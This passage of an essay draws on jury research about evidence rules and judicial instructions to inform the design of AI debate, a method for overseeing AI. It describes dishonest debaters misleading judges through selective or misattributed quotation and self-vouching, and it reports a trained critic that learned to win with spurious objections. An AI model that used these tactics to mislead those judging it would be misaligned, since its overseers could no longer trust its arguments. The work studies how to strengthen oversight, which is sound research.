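| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Human debates were the only format in which judges scored better on average than if they had stayed at 50% and stopped immediately. The ten-point gap in accuracy between human debates and human advisers was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers added the adviser format partway through the study, so the two groups of participants were not quite the same.

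Human advisers quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, but judges did worse with advisers. When an adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time, even though every highlighted quotation was genuine. Checked quotations did not protect these judges without an opponent who had read the rest of the story.

Michael and colleagues then examined every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled each mistake with one or more causes.

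| Cause | Mistaken debates | Mistakes with an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
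| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | n/a | 52% |

Judges were wrong in only about 24 debates, so 8% means two debates and 46% means 11. Even so, restricting rhetoric would probably have prevented few of these mistakes. Stopping judges from deciding too early would be a better remedy for some of them, and Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements. Jurors can't make this mistake, because they don't begin deliberating until both sides have finished. But debaters trained against a particular judge might rely on style far more than these students did.

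### Debaters trained to win

In 2024, Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-story test with language models as debaters, again marking which quotations were genuine. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a judge model preferred. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate. In the same year, Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates against copies of itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that this improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

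These results are hard to generalise because the story was hidden from the judge. A debater can help such a judge just by finding the right passage, and Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can read the passage too. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate did not significantly improve on asking a weak judge model directly when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. A future AI system may also reason better than its judge, and quotations do little to make up for that difference. Carro and colleagues cite a similar warning, from a 2024 paper, that experiments should not rely on hidden information alone.

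The 2026 training experiments avoid the problem of hidden text but don't involve quotations. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A mathematics debate has no source text for checking an objection like "step four divides by zero", but a program could check some of these claims by doing the calculation, which would serve the same purpose as checking a quotation.

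Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics sometimes offered evidence of this kind, such as an input that made a proposed program fail. In the pairings where critics helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Running the program on that input can show whether it fails, but a judge still has to interpret a quotation even when it is genuine.

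### What a quotation check misses

Suppose a clinical trial report states, "Patients on the drug had fewer heart attacks in the first month. After a year, the groups did not differ." A debater who quotes only the first sentence would pass any test of accuracy. The opponent can quote the second sentence only if it finds it and has enough characters left. In the hidden-story debates, the judge saw an average of 3.5% of the story, so it relied almost entirely on what the debaters chose to show.

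Courts have a partial remedy for selective quotation. Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can require it to introduce any other part that the fact-finder should in fairness consider at the same time. An AI debate could let the opponent add the surrounding text immediately, without the addition counting toward the opponent's quotation limit. This would solve the problem in the heart attack example, but not if the contrary evidence was in an appendix that neither debater had read.

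A debater can also draw a false conclusion from a complete and accurate quotation. For example, a debater might quote the report's statement that nurses knew which patients were taking the drug, and conclude that the results are worthless. Whether that follows depends on what the nurses did and how the researchers counted heart attacks. Another model could check whether the quotation supports the conclusion, but like a screener applying Rule 403, it might make the same mistakes as the debate judge. Courts leave the opposing lawyer to challenge such reasoning and the jury to assess it. Critics of adversarial litigation say this favours the more skilful advocate.

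Exact matching also can't show whether a source endorses the words in a quotation. A character in a story may be lying, and a scientific paper may describe a theory in order to reject it. The debater should have to say who is making the claim, and the opponent should be able to challenge that answer.

Some true claims can't be supported by a short quotation. No passage can prove that a report never mentions side effects, and a conclusion about a character's motives may depend on dozens of small hints. A strict version of the courtroom rule would bar such claims, because the judge would have only the debater's word for them. But if the claim about side effects is false, an opponent who has the report can disprove it with one quotation. If the opponent doesn't, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. Michael and colleagues suspect that this is why human debaters needed fewer quotations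 than human advisers did.

AI debaters should therefore be allowed to make claims about a source without quoting it, as long as the judge can see which claims lack a supporting quotation and the opponent has a chance to reply. They should not be allowed to support those claims by vouching for themselves. A debater defending an assigned answer has a reason to say "I have read the whole report and I am certain" whether or not the answer is right, so the statement gives the judge almost no information.

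## Telling jurors to disregard evidence or limit its use

A rule against vouching does little good once the debate judge has read "I am certain". Courts have the same problem when a witness blurts out something the rules exclude, or when the rules allow evidence for only one purpose. The trial judge then relies on an instruction telling jurors to disregard the evidence or limit their use of it.

### Two kinds of instruction

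A judge can tell jurors to disregard a piece of evidence entirely, or give a limiting instruction, which rules out only some uses of it. Suppose the bystander in the cycling case says that a neighbour told him the driver had been drinking. This is hearsay, so the judge tells the jurors to ignore it.

Suppose a mechanic had warned the depot manager that the van's brakes were failing. The trial judge may let the jurors use the warning to decide whether the company knew of a possible danger, but not to decide whether the brakes were failing.

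Courts presume that jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence or limit its use. The US Supreme Court repeated this presumption in *Samia v. United States*. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a note for trial lawyers, argues that the presumption makes the federal rule on limiting instructions the most powerful evidence rule, because that rule can justify admitting almost anything.

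Individual judges have been less confident. Learned Hand, a federal appeal judge, wrote in 1932 that a limiting instruction requires "a mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers. Another federal appeal court compared an instruction to disregard to throwing a skunk into the jury box and telling the jurors not to smell it. The legal scholar David Sklansky collected remarks like these in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) to argue that they are too pessimistic.

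Appeal courts sometimes rely on the pessimistic view. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, describe the case of John Poole, who was 18 when a Michigan court sentenced him to life in prison without parole. Jurors had heard a hearsay statement in which Poole's uncle implicated him, and Poole argued on appeal that his lawyer had failed him by not objecting. The court disagreed, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jurors' attention to it. If the lawyer had objected and the judge had given that instruction, an appeal court would normally have presumed that it worked.

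### Measuring what remains

The residual effect is the share of an item's influence that remains after jurors are told to disregard it. Measuring it requires three groups of mock jurors who decide the same case. Let C be the conviction rate among those who never hear the item, A the rate among those who hear it as admitted evidence, and I the rate among those who hear it and are then told to ignore it. The residual effect is (I − C)/(A − C).

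Suppose C is 40%, A is 60% and I is 45%. The item raises convictions by 20 percentage points when the judge admits it and by 5 points after the instruction, so the residual effect is 5/20, or 25%. Zero means the instruction worked perfectly, and 100% means it did nothing. A result above 100% means the instruction backfired, and one below zero means jurors overcorrected, convicting less often than if they had never heard the item.

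Many experiments leave out one of the groups. Sklansky complains that some researchers compare only I with C, which is like testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill. That comparison can show whether an instruction eliminated the evidence's effect, but not whether it reduced it. Wissler and Saks's experiment on past convictions has this weakness. Everyone who read about a conviction also received the limiting instruction, so the experiment can't show whether, or by how much, guilty verdicts would have increased without it.

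Small groups make estimates unreliable even when a study includes all three. With 100 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between I and C by about seven points. Even with no error in A, a true residual effect of 25% could easily be measured as −10% or 60%. Sklansky found that researchers sometimes treat the lack of a statistically significant difference between A and I as proof that the instruction had no effect, but samples this small can't prove that.

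The formula works better for instructions to disregard evidence than for limiting instructions, because jurors who follow a limiting instruction may still let the evidence affect their verdict in the permitted way. For example, they may use the mechanic's warning to decide what the company knew. Researchers could ask jurors separately whether the brakes were failing and whether the company knew of a danger, then apply the formula only to the answers about the brakes.

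### What the experiments found

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Instructions to ignore inadmissible evidence did not fully remove its influence on verdicts. A small but consistent effect remained in favour of whichever side the evidence supported, prosecution or defence.

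Both sides of the argument cite this analysis. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* treats it as the most important proof that instructions are inadequate, while Sklansky concludes from it that they work imperfectly. The comparison with admitted evidence is important because a small remaining effect, taken alone, could mean either that instructions removed most of a large influence or that they removed none of a small one.

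Objections complicate that comparison. Steblay and colleagues found that an objection makes evidence stand out if the trial judge then admits it, so A depends partly on whether anyone objected. Reinard and Reynolds (1976) allowed for this by dividing 60 college students into four groups. One group did not receive the disputed testimony, one received it without any objection, one read that the judge had admitted it, and one read that the judge had excluded it. The students did not disregard the excluded testimony, but groups of about 15 were too small to show how much influence it kept.

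Sklansky lists 33 published studies of mock jurors, and the studies' results vary widely. Twenty of the studies fall into five groups according to what the jurors had to do.

| Instruction | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Use a past conviction only for a permitted purpose | 6 | No benefit in any of them, and it backfired in one |
| Consider the evidence on each charge separately | 4 | No effect in two, partial success in one, fewer convictions in one |
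| Disregard a wiretap | 4 | Some effect remained in one; weaker effect in another, especially after deliberation; success in two depended on the charge or the reason given |
| Disregard news reports from before the trial | 3 | Jurors complied in one, and three of four juries complied in another; in the third, the reports had not raised convictions anyway |
| Disregard police testimony | 3 | Backfired in one; worked fully in another if jurors deliberated; worked in the third only if the instruction was elaborate |

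The content of the evidence also seems to matter. In two experiments reported in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009), mock jurors ignored neutral evidence but had more difficulty ignoring unusual evidence.

In *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed 288 college students a videotaped trial of a man accused of robbing a liquor store and murdering its owner. Some students heard inadmissible evidence for conviction, some heard inadmissible evidence for acquittal, and the rest heard neither. The evidence for acquittal made students less likely to convict, but the evidence for conviction had no significant effect. No students heard the evidence for conviction as admitted evidence, so it may have been too weak to affect the verdict even if admitted.

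The students also misjudged their own reactions. Those who had heard the evidence for conviction thought it had influenced them, while those who had heard the evidence for acquittal thought it had not. Asking a debate judge whether a forbidden argument affected the decision is therefore a poor substitute for running the debate without that argument.

### Why the stated reason matters

Kassin and Sommers (1997) gave mock jurors different reasons for excluding a wiretap recording. Jurors who were told it was unreliable followed the instruction to disregard it, but those who were told it had been obtained illegally convicted more often.

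Steblay and colleagues found the same pattern across many studies of evidence for the prosecution. The evidence kept more of its influence when the trial judge gave no reason for excluding it or said it was illegally obtained than when the judge said it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant.

This suggests that jurors often could ignore the evidence but don't want to. An illegal wiretap can still record a true statement, and its illegality gives a juror who wants the right verdict no reason to doubt that statement. The same motive may explain Thompson and colleagues' result, since a juror who has heard evidence that a man is innocent may refuse to convict him even if the rules exclude that evidence. Thompson and colleagues did not know the reason for their result. They also varied whether the trial judge stressed due process or an accurate verdict, and it made no difference.

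Explaining why evidence was excluded doesn't always help jurors disregard it. In a 1995 experiment by Pickel, mock jurors ignored hearsay whether or not they heard a legal explanation for its exclusion, but they ignored a past conviction only when they heard no explanation. An unconvincing explanation may simply remind jurors of the evidence.

A debate judge who has to ignore something should therefore be told what is wrong with it, if anything is. If a quotation does not appear in the source, the judge has grounds to doubt the claim. But exceeding a word limit is no reason to doubt what the debater wrote, so even a conscientious judge may go on believing the extra material.

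### Thought suppression, resistance and stories

Instructions can also fail when jurors accept the reason for them. Leo Tolstoy recalled a childhood game in which he had to stand in a corner and not think of a white bear, which he never managed. The psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes predicts that people whose minds are busy become more sensitive to whatever they are trying to suppress. Jurors' minds are busy because they have to follow testimony, rival arguments and a long list of legal instructions. If the theory is right, an instruction can fail even with jurors who are doing their best to obey it, and will fail more often in complicated cases.

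Psychological reactance is a different process, in which people try to reassert a freedom they feel someone is restricting. It predicts that a stern instruction will do worse than a mild one. A 1977 experiment by Wolf and Montgomery fits this prediction: mock jurors ignored excluded police testimony only if the judge did not also admonish them. But the lawyer had objected on the peculiar ground that a stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer saw the defendant do, so jurors may have been reacting to an order that made no sense. In a 2008 experiment, Demaine found that an elaborate instruction to disregard police testimony worked while a minimal one did not, which is hard to reconcile with reactance as a general explanation.

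The story model suggests that the problem comes from how jurors combine evidence. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s. They proposed that jurors build a story from the evidence, their knowledge of the world, and their expectations about why people act as they do, and that they prefer the story that is most coherent and fits the most evidence. The trial judge then explains the legal categories, such as murder and manslaughter, and jurors look for the one that matches their story.

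In this model, the evidence shapes the jurors' story, which in turn shapes how they interpret the evidence. Suppose the jurors in the cycling case hear the neighbour's claim that the driver had been drinking. They may then take the driver's slow answers to a police officer as a sign of drunkenness, when they would otherwise have attributed them to shock. A judge who tells the jurors to ignore the neighbour's claim isn't telling them to reconsider the slow answers.

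Sklansky accepts the model but not the conclusion that instructions must fail. He argues that jurors have to revise their stories as new witnesses appear, so they may also be able to remove a piece of evidence. They already decide what a story has to explain, and leave out irrelevant things they see, such as the courtroom furniture. A little evidence supports him. Thompson and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence did not change how jurors rated the strength of the admissible evidence, although it should have if forbidden evidence affects how jurors judge everything else.

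These explanations call for different remedies. If a forbidden passage has distorted how the judge of a written debate understands the rest, rereading the transcript with that passage removed would help the judge reinterpret what remains. This would not help a judge who still believes the forbidden claim.

### Four additions to the standard instruction

Fein and colleagues (1997) reduced the influence of inadmissible evidence by making mock jurors suspicious of it. In one experiment, the defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing the evidence, and jurors reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never heard it.

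Sandberg and colleagues combined that idea with three others. Their mock jurors read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. They also learned that he had an old conviction, which the trial judge told them to disregard. In the suspicion version, the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak. In other versions, the trial judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones. Others asked jurors at the start to commit to ignoring inadmissible evidence, or asked them for advice that would help future jurors ignore it.

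The first experiment tested every possible combination of the four additions on 322 people. Of the 15 effects and interactions that Sandberg and colleagues tested, only the interaction of all four was statistically significant, and they took this as support for using the whole package. Chance alone would produce at least one significant result in 15 independent tests about 54% of the time. Also, under the coding they used, the interaction compares people who received none, two or four additions with people who received one or three, so it doesn't compare the full package with no additions.

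The second experiment tested the package directly on another 624 people.

| What jurors met | Convicted |
|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 70 of 161 (43.5%) |
| Old conviction, no objection | 68 of 152 (44.7%) |
| Old conviction, standard instruction to disregard | 72 of 155 (46.5%) |
| Old conviction, standard instruction and all four additions | 58 of 156 (37.2%) |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall. The package's advantage over the standard instruction was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in one direction (*p* = 0.049).

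The residual effect is meaningless here because the old conviction raised the conviction rate by barely more than one percentage point when nobody objected to it. Dividing by such a small number gives a residual effect of about 240% for the standard instruction and −500% for the package. Sandberg and colleagues present the result for the standard instruction as further evidence that such instructions fail, but they admit that the old conviction's lack of effect could explain it, since there was little influence for the instruction to remove.

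The package may also have worked for a reason unrelated to disregarding evidence. Jurors who received it convicted less often than those who never heard about the old conviction. One addition was a lawyer's argument that the prosecution's case was weak, which might have lowered convictions on its own.

### Disregarding without forgetting

Sklansky's main argument is that critics have confused disregarding evidence with forgetting it. Jurors who are told to disregard an item must leave it out of their reasoning, but they don't have to erase it from memory, which nobody can do on command. All legal rules depend on people being able to do something similar. A judge who applies a statute must treat some facts as decisive and set others aside, however interesting they are. If people could not do this, the whole idea of law would be in doubt, as would jury trials.

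Experiments on judges test that claim well, because judges have more practice than most people at setting facts aside. When a judge tries a case without a jury, appeal courts presume that any inadmissible evidence did not influence the judge's decision. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this presumption in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) by giving judges simulated cases.

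The judges had difficulty ignoring a party's demand during settlement talks, a confidential conversation between a lawyer and client, and an alleged rape victim's sexual history. A plaintiff's criminal convictions and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing also affected their decisions. This happened even when the judges had been reminded that the information was inadmissible or had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

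They did better in two situations. They could ignore information that the authorities had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel, and they could ignore what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had had probable cause (good enough grounds) for it.

Jurors seem to find the second task harder. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) describes a study by the political scientist Jonathan Casper of mock claims against police for illegal searches. Jurors awarded punitive damages in 52% of cases when they knew that the search had uncovered wrongdoing, compared with more than 65% when it had not or when they didn't know the result. This difference appeared even though the trial judge had ordered them to ignore the result. But the comparison with judges doesn't show that legal training made the difference, because Casper's jurors were deciding how much the police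 deserved punishment, while the judges were applying a legal test.

Wistrich and colleagues conclude that judges generally can't avoid being influenced by relevant information they know about. This weakens Sklansky's argument from legal practice but doesn't refute it, since the judges did succeed at some tasks. The finding also adds experimental support for a separate screener, since ruling soundly on an item did not protect these judges from its influence.

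### When partial success is enough

Sklansky also argues that an instruction can be worth giving even if it doesn't work perfectly. Courts often exclude evidence because they expect jurors to give it too much weight, and then an instruction needs only to reduce the weight jurors give it.

In the earlier example of an overweighted item, the fact-finder put the probability of answer A at 71% when it should have been 33%. Suppose an instruction to disregard the item only reduced its influence to the proper level. The fact-finder would then reach the correct 33%, rather than the 20% that perfect obedience would have given.

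Nobody can count on an instruction to leave evidence with exactly the right amount of influence, and the argument doesn't cover every kind of evidence. Sklansky accepts, for instance, that even a small chance that an appeal to racial prejudice influenced the verdict may be too much. He wants courts to ask how well a particular instruction is likely to work and how well it needs to work.

He also thinks the experiments understate how often instructions succeed, partly because some of the instructions were hopeless. Greene and Dodge (1995) told mock jurors in a bank robbery case to use the result of an earlier trial only to help determine who had committed the robbery. Jurors could follow that instruction exactly and still reason that a man who had robbed before had robbed again. Real instructions can be just as bad. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), prosecutors asked character witnesses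 whether they had heard that the defendant had been arrested in 1920 for receiving stolen goods, and the witnesses said no. The trial judge told the jurors not to assume the arrest had happened, but to consider the question when weighing what the witnesses said. The Supreme Court approved this instruction while acknowledging that jurors probably found it "almost unintelligible".

Sklansky suspects that psychologists have been readier to publish findings that these instructions fail than findings that they work, because failures embarrass the courts. He can't say how large this bias is, but he gives an example of selective reading. A 1973 study by Cornish and Sealy at the London School of Economics found that an instruction completely removed the effect of a past conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Later authors reported that it had worked in only one of the cases, only slightly,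 or not at all.

Sklansky's defence is weakest for the instruction to use a defendant's record only to judge whether he is telling the truth. Experiments have repeatedly found that this instruction has no effect or backfires. Sklansky agrees that it works badly, but he blames the rule behind it. A guilty defendant who testifies has an obvious reason to deny the crime whether or not he has a record, so an old burglary conviction is weak evidence of whether he would lie. It is better evidence of whether he might commit another burglary, but the instruction forbids jurors to draw that inference.

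### Whether deliberation helps

Most mock jurors in these experiments decide alone, whereas real jurors have to give reasons to one another. Sklansky thinks this makes forbidden reasoning harder, because other jurors can object to it. Carretta and Moreland (1983) observed mock jurors reminding one another to set inadmissible evidence aside. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard police testimony seemed fully effective for jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who did not.

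There is still little evidence on how well these instructions work when jurors deliberate. Only four of the tests that Steblay and colleagues analysed measured verdicts after deliberation. The mock jurors in Hans and Doob (1976) deliberated but still did not follow an instruction to use a past conviction only for judging credibility. Juries studied by Hastie and colleagues did appear to follow instructions, but the researchers warned that jurors may behave unusually well when social scientists are watching.

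Kerwin and Shaffer also found that deliberating jurors changed their verdicts in response to the instruction, but not their private beliefs. That may be good enough in a criminal trial, because the verdict is what counts. It would be less useful in an AI debate that asks the judge for a probability, since a judge who answers honestly reports a belief. A panel of debate judges might stop one another from using the forbidden item in their arguments and still give probabilities that reflect it.

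### Confessions that courts keep from the jury

In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that jurors can't be trusted to ignore a confession that is inadmissible because it was involuntary. Kassin and Sukel (1997) found that mock jurors used a confession even after the judge had told them to disregard it.

When two people are tried together, one may already have confessed and named the other as an accomplice. The confession is admissible against the person who made it but not against the other defendant, who can't cross-examine someone who chooses not to testify. In 1957 the Supreme Court accepted a limiting instruction in this situation. It reversed that position in *Bruton v. United States* (1968), writing that "the practical and human limitations of the jury system cannot be ignored". *§ 8.06 Effectiveness of Limiting Instructions*, from an evidence textbook, calls *Bruton*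 one of the few times that the Court has rejected the maxim that jurors follow instructions.

Justices White and Harlan disagreed, arguing that jurors could understand that a confession is good evidence against the person who made it, but that what he says about an accomplice is probably unreliable because he may want to shift the blame. Other instructions work better when jurors have this kind of reason to follow them. Sklansky thinks researchers are hardly closer to settling the dispute than the justices were in 1968.

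Under *Bruton*, courts must admit many such statements against both defendants or against neither, though editing is sometimes another option. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describes a recorded interview in which a detective told a suspect, "I know that you were right there". Jurors could use those words to understand the suspect's replies, but not as evidence that he had been there. A brief in that case urged courts to cut such remarks from recordings instead of relying on a jury instruction.

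The designers of a written AI debate can cut a passage in seconds and, if the judge has already read it, give the edited transcript to a new judge. A court would have to declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors. Instructions to disregard evidence therefore matter less in AI debate, except where suitable judges are scarce.

Evidence with both a proper and an improper use is harder to handle, because deleting it loses the proper use too. Designers could have different judges decide the questions it bears on. In the cycling case, one judge could read the mechanic's warning and decide what the company knew, while another, who never sees the warning, decides whether the brakes were failing. Neither would need to perform Hand's "mental gymnastic" of using evidence for one purpose and ignoring it for another. The method works only when the two questions are separate.

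## Instructions on how to weigh evidence

Trial judges tell jurors which evidence to ignore and how to reason about the rest. Designers of AI debates do much the same when they write guidelines for the debate judge. Jury research shows how such guidance can go wrong, even when jurors say they understand it.

### What trial judges tell jurors about reasoning

An instruction on the burden of proof explains which side must persuade the jurors and how sure the jurors must be. In the cycling case, the cyclist must show that the driver was more likely careless than not. If the jurors find both accounts equally likely, she loses. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court has required trial judges to explain that standard to every criminal jury since *In re Winship* (1970), as Severance and Loftus (1982) note in *Improving the Ability of Jurors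 to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions*.

Trial judges also remind jurors, as in the Texas instructions, that what lawyers say is not evidence. Guidance on witnesses varies much more. A short instruction used in Florida gives jurors general questions to consider, such as whether a witness seemed to have an accurate memory. New Jersey's instruction on eyewitnesses explains how stress, distance, lighting, a visible weapon and the passage of time can each make an identification less reliable.

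Committees of judges and lawyers write most of these instructions. Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012) explain in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* that the committees want wording that will survive an appeal, and have paid little attention to whether other people can follow it. Illinois once told jurors what to do if they did not unanimously find "no mitigating factors sufficient to preclude imposition of a death sentence". Most of the words are familiar, but the full sentence contains four negatives. A later version told jurors to choose a punishment other than death if, after weighing the factors, at least one of them thought death was inappropriate.

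### How much jurors understand

In 1979, Robert and Veda Charrow published the classic study of how well people understand jury instructions. They asked jurors to paraphrase instructions, and the jurors got 54% of the essential points right. Other researchers have found similar results. Mock jurors in a death penalty experiment scored 47%, and people who had served on civil juries in Wyoming scored 58% on a questionnaire about their instructions.

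Severance and Loftus blame jurors' difficulty understanding instructions on syntax, the way judges present the instructions, and unfamiliar legal terms. Randall (2019) gives the example "Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon", which combines a rare noun with a double negative. California's plain version, adopted in 2003 and quoted in *Tackling Legalese* (2014), is "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." Randall, Cherry and Montag (2021), in *Collaborations in the Courthouse*, also found that passive verbs and legal jargon made instructions harder to understand.

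Charrow and Charrow found that people understood their rewritten instructions better than the originals, and Diamond and colleagues cite several later experiments in which rewriting substantially improved comprehension. Severance, Greene and Loftus (1984), in *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand*, simplified the instructions on reasonable doubt, criminal intent and past convictions, and judges rated the new versions favourably. Even so, by 2012 California was the only US jurisdiction that had substantially rewritten its standard instructions in plain English.

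Jurors are bad at judging how well they understand their instructions. In one survey of former criminal jurors, 84% said the law was clear to them after the instructions. Another survey, however, found that jurors who had received an instruction on a legal point rarely understood that point better than jurors who had not. The designers of an AI debate should therefore test whether a debate judge understands a guideline by asking the judge to apply it to an example, because they will learn very little from asking whether it is clear.

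### Recorded deliberations in Arizona

Comprehension tests usually question people one at a time, but real jurors can correct one another. With permission from Arizona's Supreme Court, Diamond and colleagues filmed the deliberations of 50 civil juries, about half of them in car accident cases. They transcribed all 78,864 comments and checked those about the law against the instructions the jury had received.

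| Comments about the law | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10,702 | 79.2% |
| Wrong because a juror misunderstood | 2,169 | 16.0% |
| Wrong because a juror rejected the rule | 438 | 3.2% |
| Unclear | 210 | 1.6% |

These comments made up 17.1% of everything the jurors said. In an earlier study of mock juries, only 51% of comments about the instructions were correct. The Arizona figure may even be too low, because the researchers counted every mistake but left out many correct remarks that jurors might have made without any instructions.

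The Arizona jurors also used the general instructions that apply to every case. On 62% of the juries, someone warned another juror not to speculate. When one juror wondered whether an injured man had received pay for the hours he missed, another interrupted to say they couldn't consider it.

Still, the juries made an average of 52 legal errors each, and six juries made more than 100. Most verdicts seemed unaffected, but mistakes about the law influenced several awards of damages. Diamond and colleagues conclude that apparent conflicts and omissions in the instructions caused jurors more trouble than jargon did. One jury asked whether it had to find for the plaintiff because the defendant had admitted negligence. Plainer wording alone would not prevent that question, since it concerns how admitting negligence relates to the other things a plaintiff must prove.

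The sample probably favours the juries somewhat. All the lawyers and parties in a case had to agree to filming, and they did in only 22% of eligible trials. Every juror also had a copy of the instructions, which averaged 17 pages, and on 46 of the 50 juries someone read part of them aloud. By contrast, a national survey published in 2007 found that juries received no written copy in almost a third of state trials and a fifth of federal ones. Each juror had a personal copy in only 33% of state trials and 39% of federal trials. Because every Arizona juror had a copy, the recordings can't show how much the copies improved accuracy.

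The timing of instructions may also matter. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, draws on the story model to argue that jurors need guidance on reliability before they hear the evidence, because they use the testimony to build their story, but can wait until the end to learn the legal categories. When a debate judge reads a whole transcript at once, designers can easily put its guidelines first and test whether moving them to the end changes its decisions.

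### Sensitivity and scepticism

An instruction that jurors understand and follow can still fail to improve their verdicts. For example, a warning that eyewitnesses make mistakes might make jurors trust all eyewitnesses less, which psychologists call scepticism, or make them better at telling strong identifications from weak ones, which psychologists call sensitivity.

Suppose there are 100 cases of each kind and, for simplicity, that every strong identification is right and every weak one is wrong.

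| Effect of the instruction | Convicted, strong cases | Convicted, weak cases | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 120 |
| Scepticism | 40% | 20% | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 20% | 140 |

Scepticism prevents 20 wrongful convictions but adds 20 wrongful acquittals, so the jurors are right no more often than before. A criminal court might still prefer this result because it considers wrongful convictions much worse. Sensitivity prevents the same 20 wrongful convictions without adding any wrongful acquittals.

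An experiment that used only weak cases would show convictions falling from 40% to 20% whether jurors had become more sceptical or more sensitive, so researchers need to test strong cases as well. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of 12 studies from before 1995 that tested expert testimony about eyewitnesses. Jurors became more sceptical in ten of them, but became more sensitive in only two of the eight that could measure sensitivity.

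An instruction can even make jurors less sensitive to the strength of the evidence. Since the 1970s, many US courts have used the *Telfaire* instruction, which reminds jurors to consider whether a witness had a good chance to see the offender. When the psychologist Edith Greene tested it, convictions fell from 41% to 7% in the strong case and stayed at 3% in the weak one.

### New Jersey's eyewitness instructions

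New Jersey introduced its much more detailed instruction in 2012, after the state's Supreme Court decided in *New Jersey v. Henderson* (2011) that jurors might need help with eyewitness evidence. Psychologists praised the instruction for following decades of memory research, and a director of the Innocence Project predicted that it would revolutionise how juries examine identifications.

Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the New Jersey instruction on 335 people, who watched a 30-to-40-minute video of a murder trial. In the version with strong identification evidence, the witness chose from eight photographs shown by an officer who didn't know which man was the suspect. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, showed only five photographs and told the witness afterwards that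 she had made the right choice. The instruction covered several of these faults, including the use of fewer than six photographs.

| Instruction | Convicted, strong identification | Convicted, weak identification |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction based on Florida's | 26% | 23% |
| New Jersey's instruction | 12% | 9% |

New Jersey's instruction more than halved convictions in both versions, but the gap between the versions stayed at three percentage points. Each group had only about 80 people, so the measured change in that gap would typically be off by about eight points through chance alone. A large gain in sensitivity is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

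Papailiou and colleagues suggest several explanations. The long instruction took about 15 minutes to read aloud, compared with five for the short one, so it may have kept jurors thinking about mistakes for longer. Jurors may also have taken the judge's long warning as a hint that the witness was wrong. Or they may not have known how to apply vague terms such as "high levels of stress", although that can't explain why they overlooked a lineup with too few photographs. Jurors rated their understanding at about 5.5 out of 6 with either instruction, which suggests that they didn't misunderstand it, but such self-ratings are often wrong.

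Other researchers found that New Jersey's instruction had less effect. In *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017), 452 people watched trial videos, and no version of the instruction changed their verdicts. The jurors could tell good police procedures from bad ones without the instruction, but they overlooked poor viewing conditions during the crime even with it. *Henderson Instructions* (Dillon, Jones and colleagues, 2017), an experiment with 468 people, found that the instruction made jurors more sceptical of the identification but didn't change their verdicts.

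Deliberation didn't help either. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom* (Bergold, Jones and colleagues, 2021), 79 mock juries discussed an attempted rape case, and the instruction affected neither the juries' verdicts nor those of individual jurors.

### Instructions that improved sensitivity

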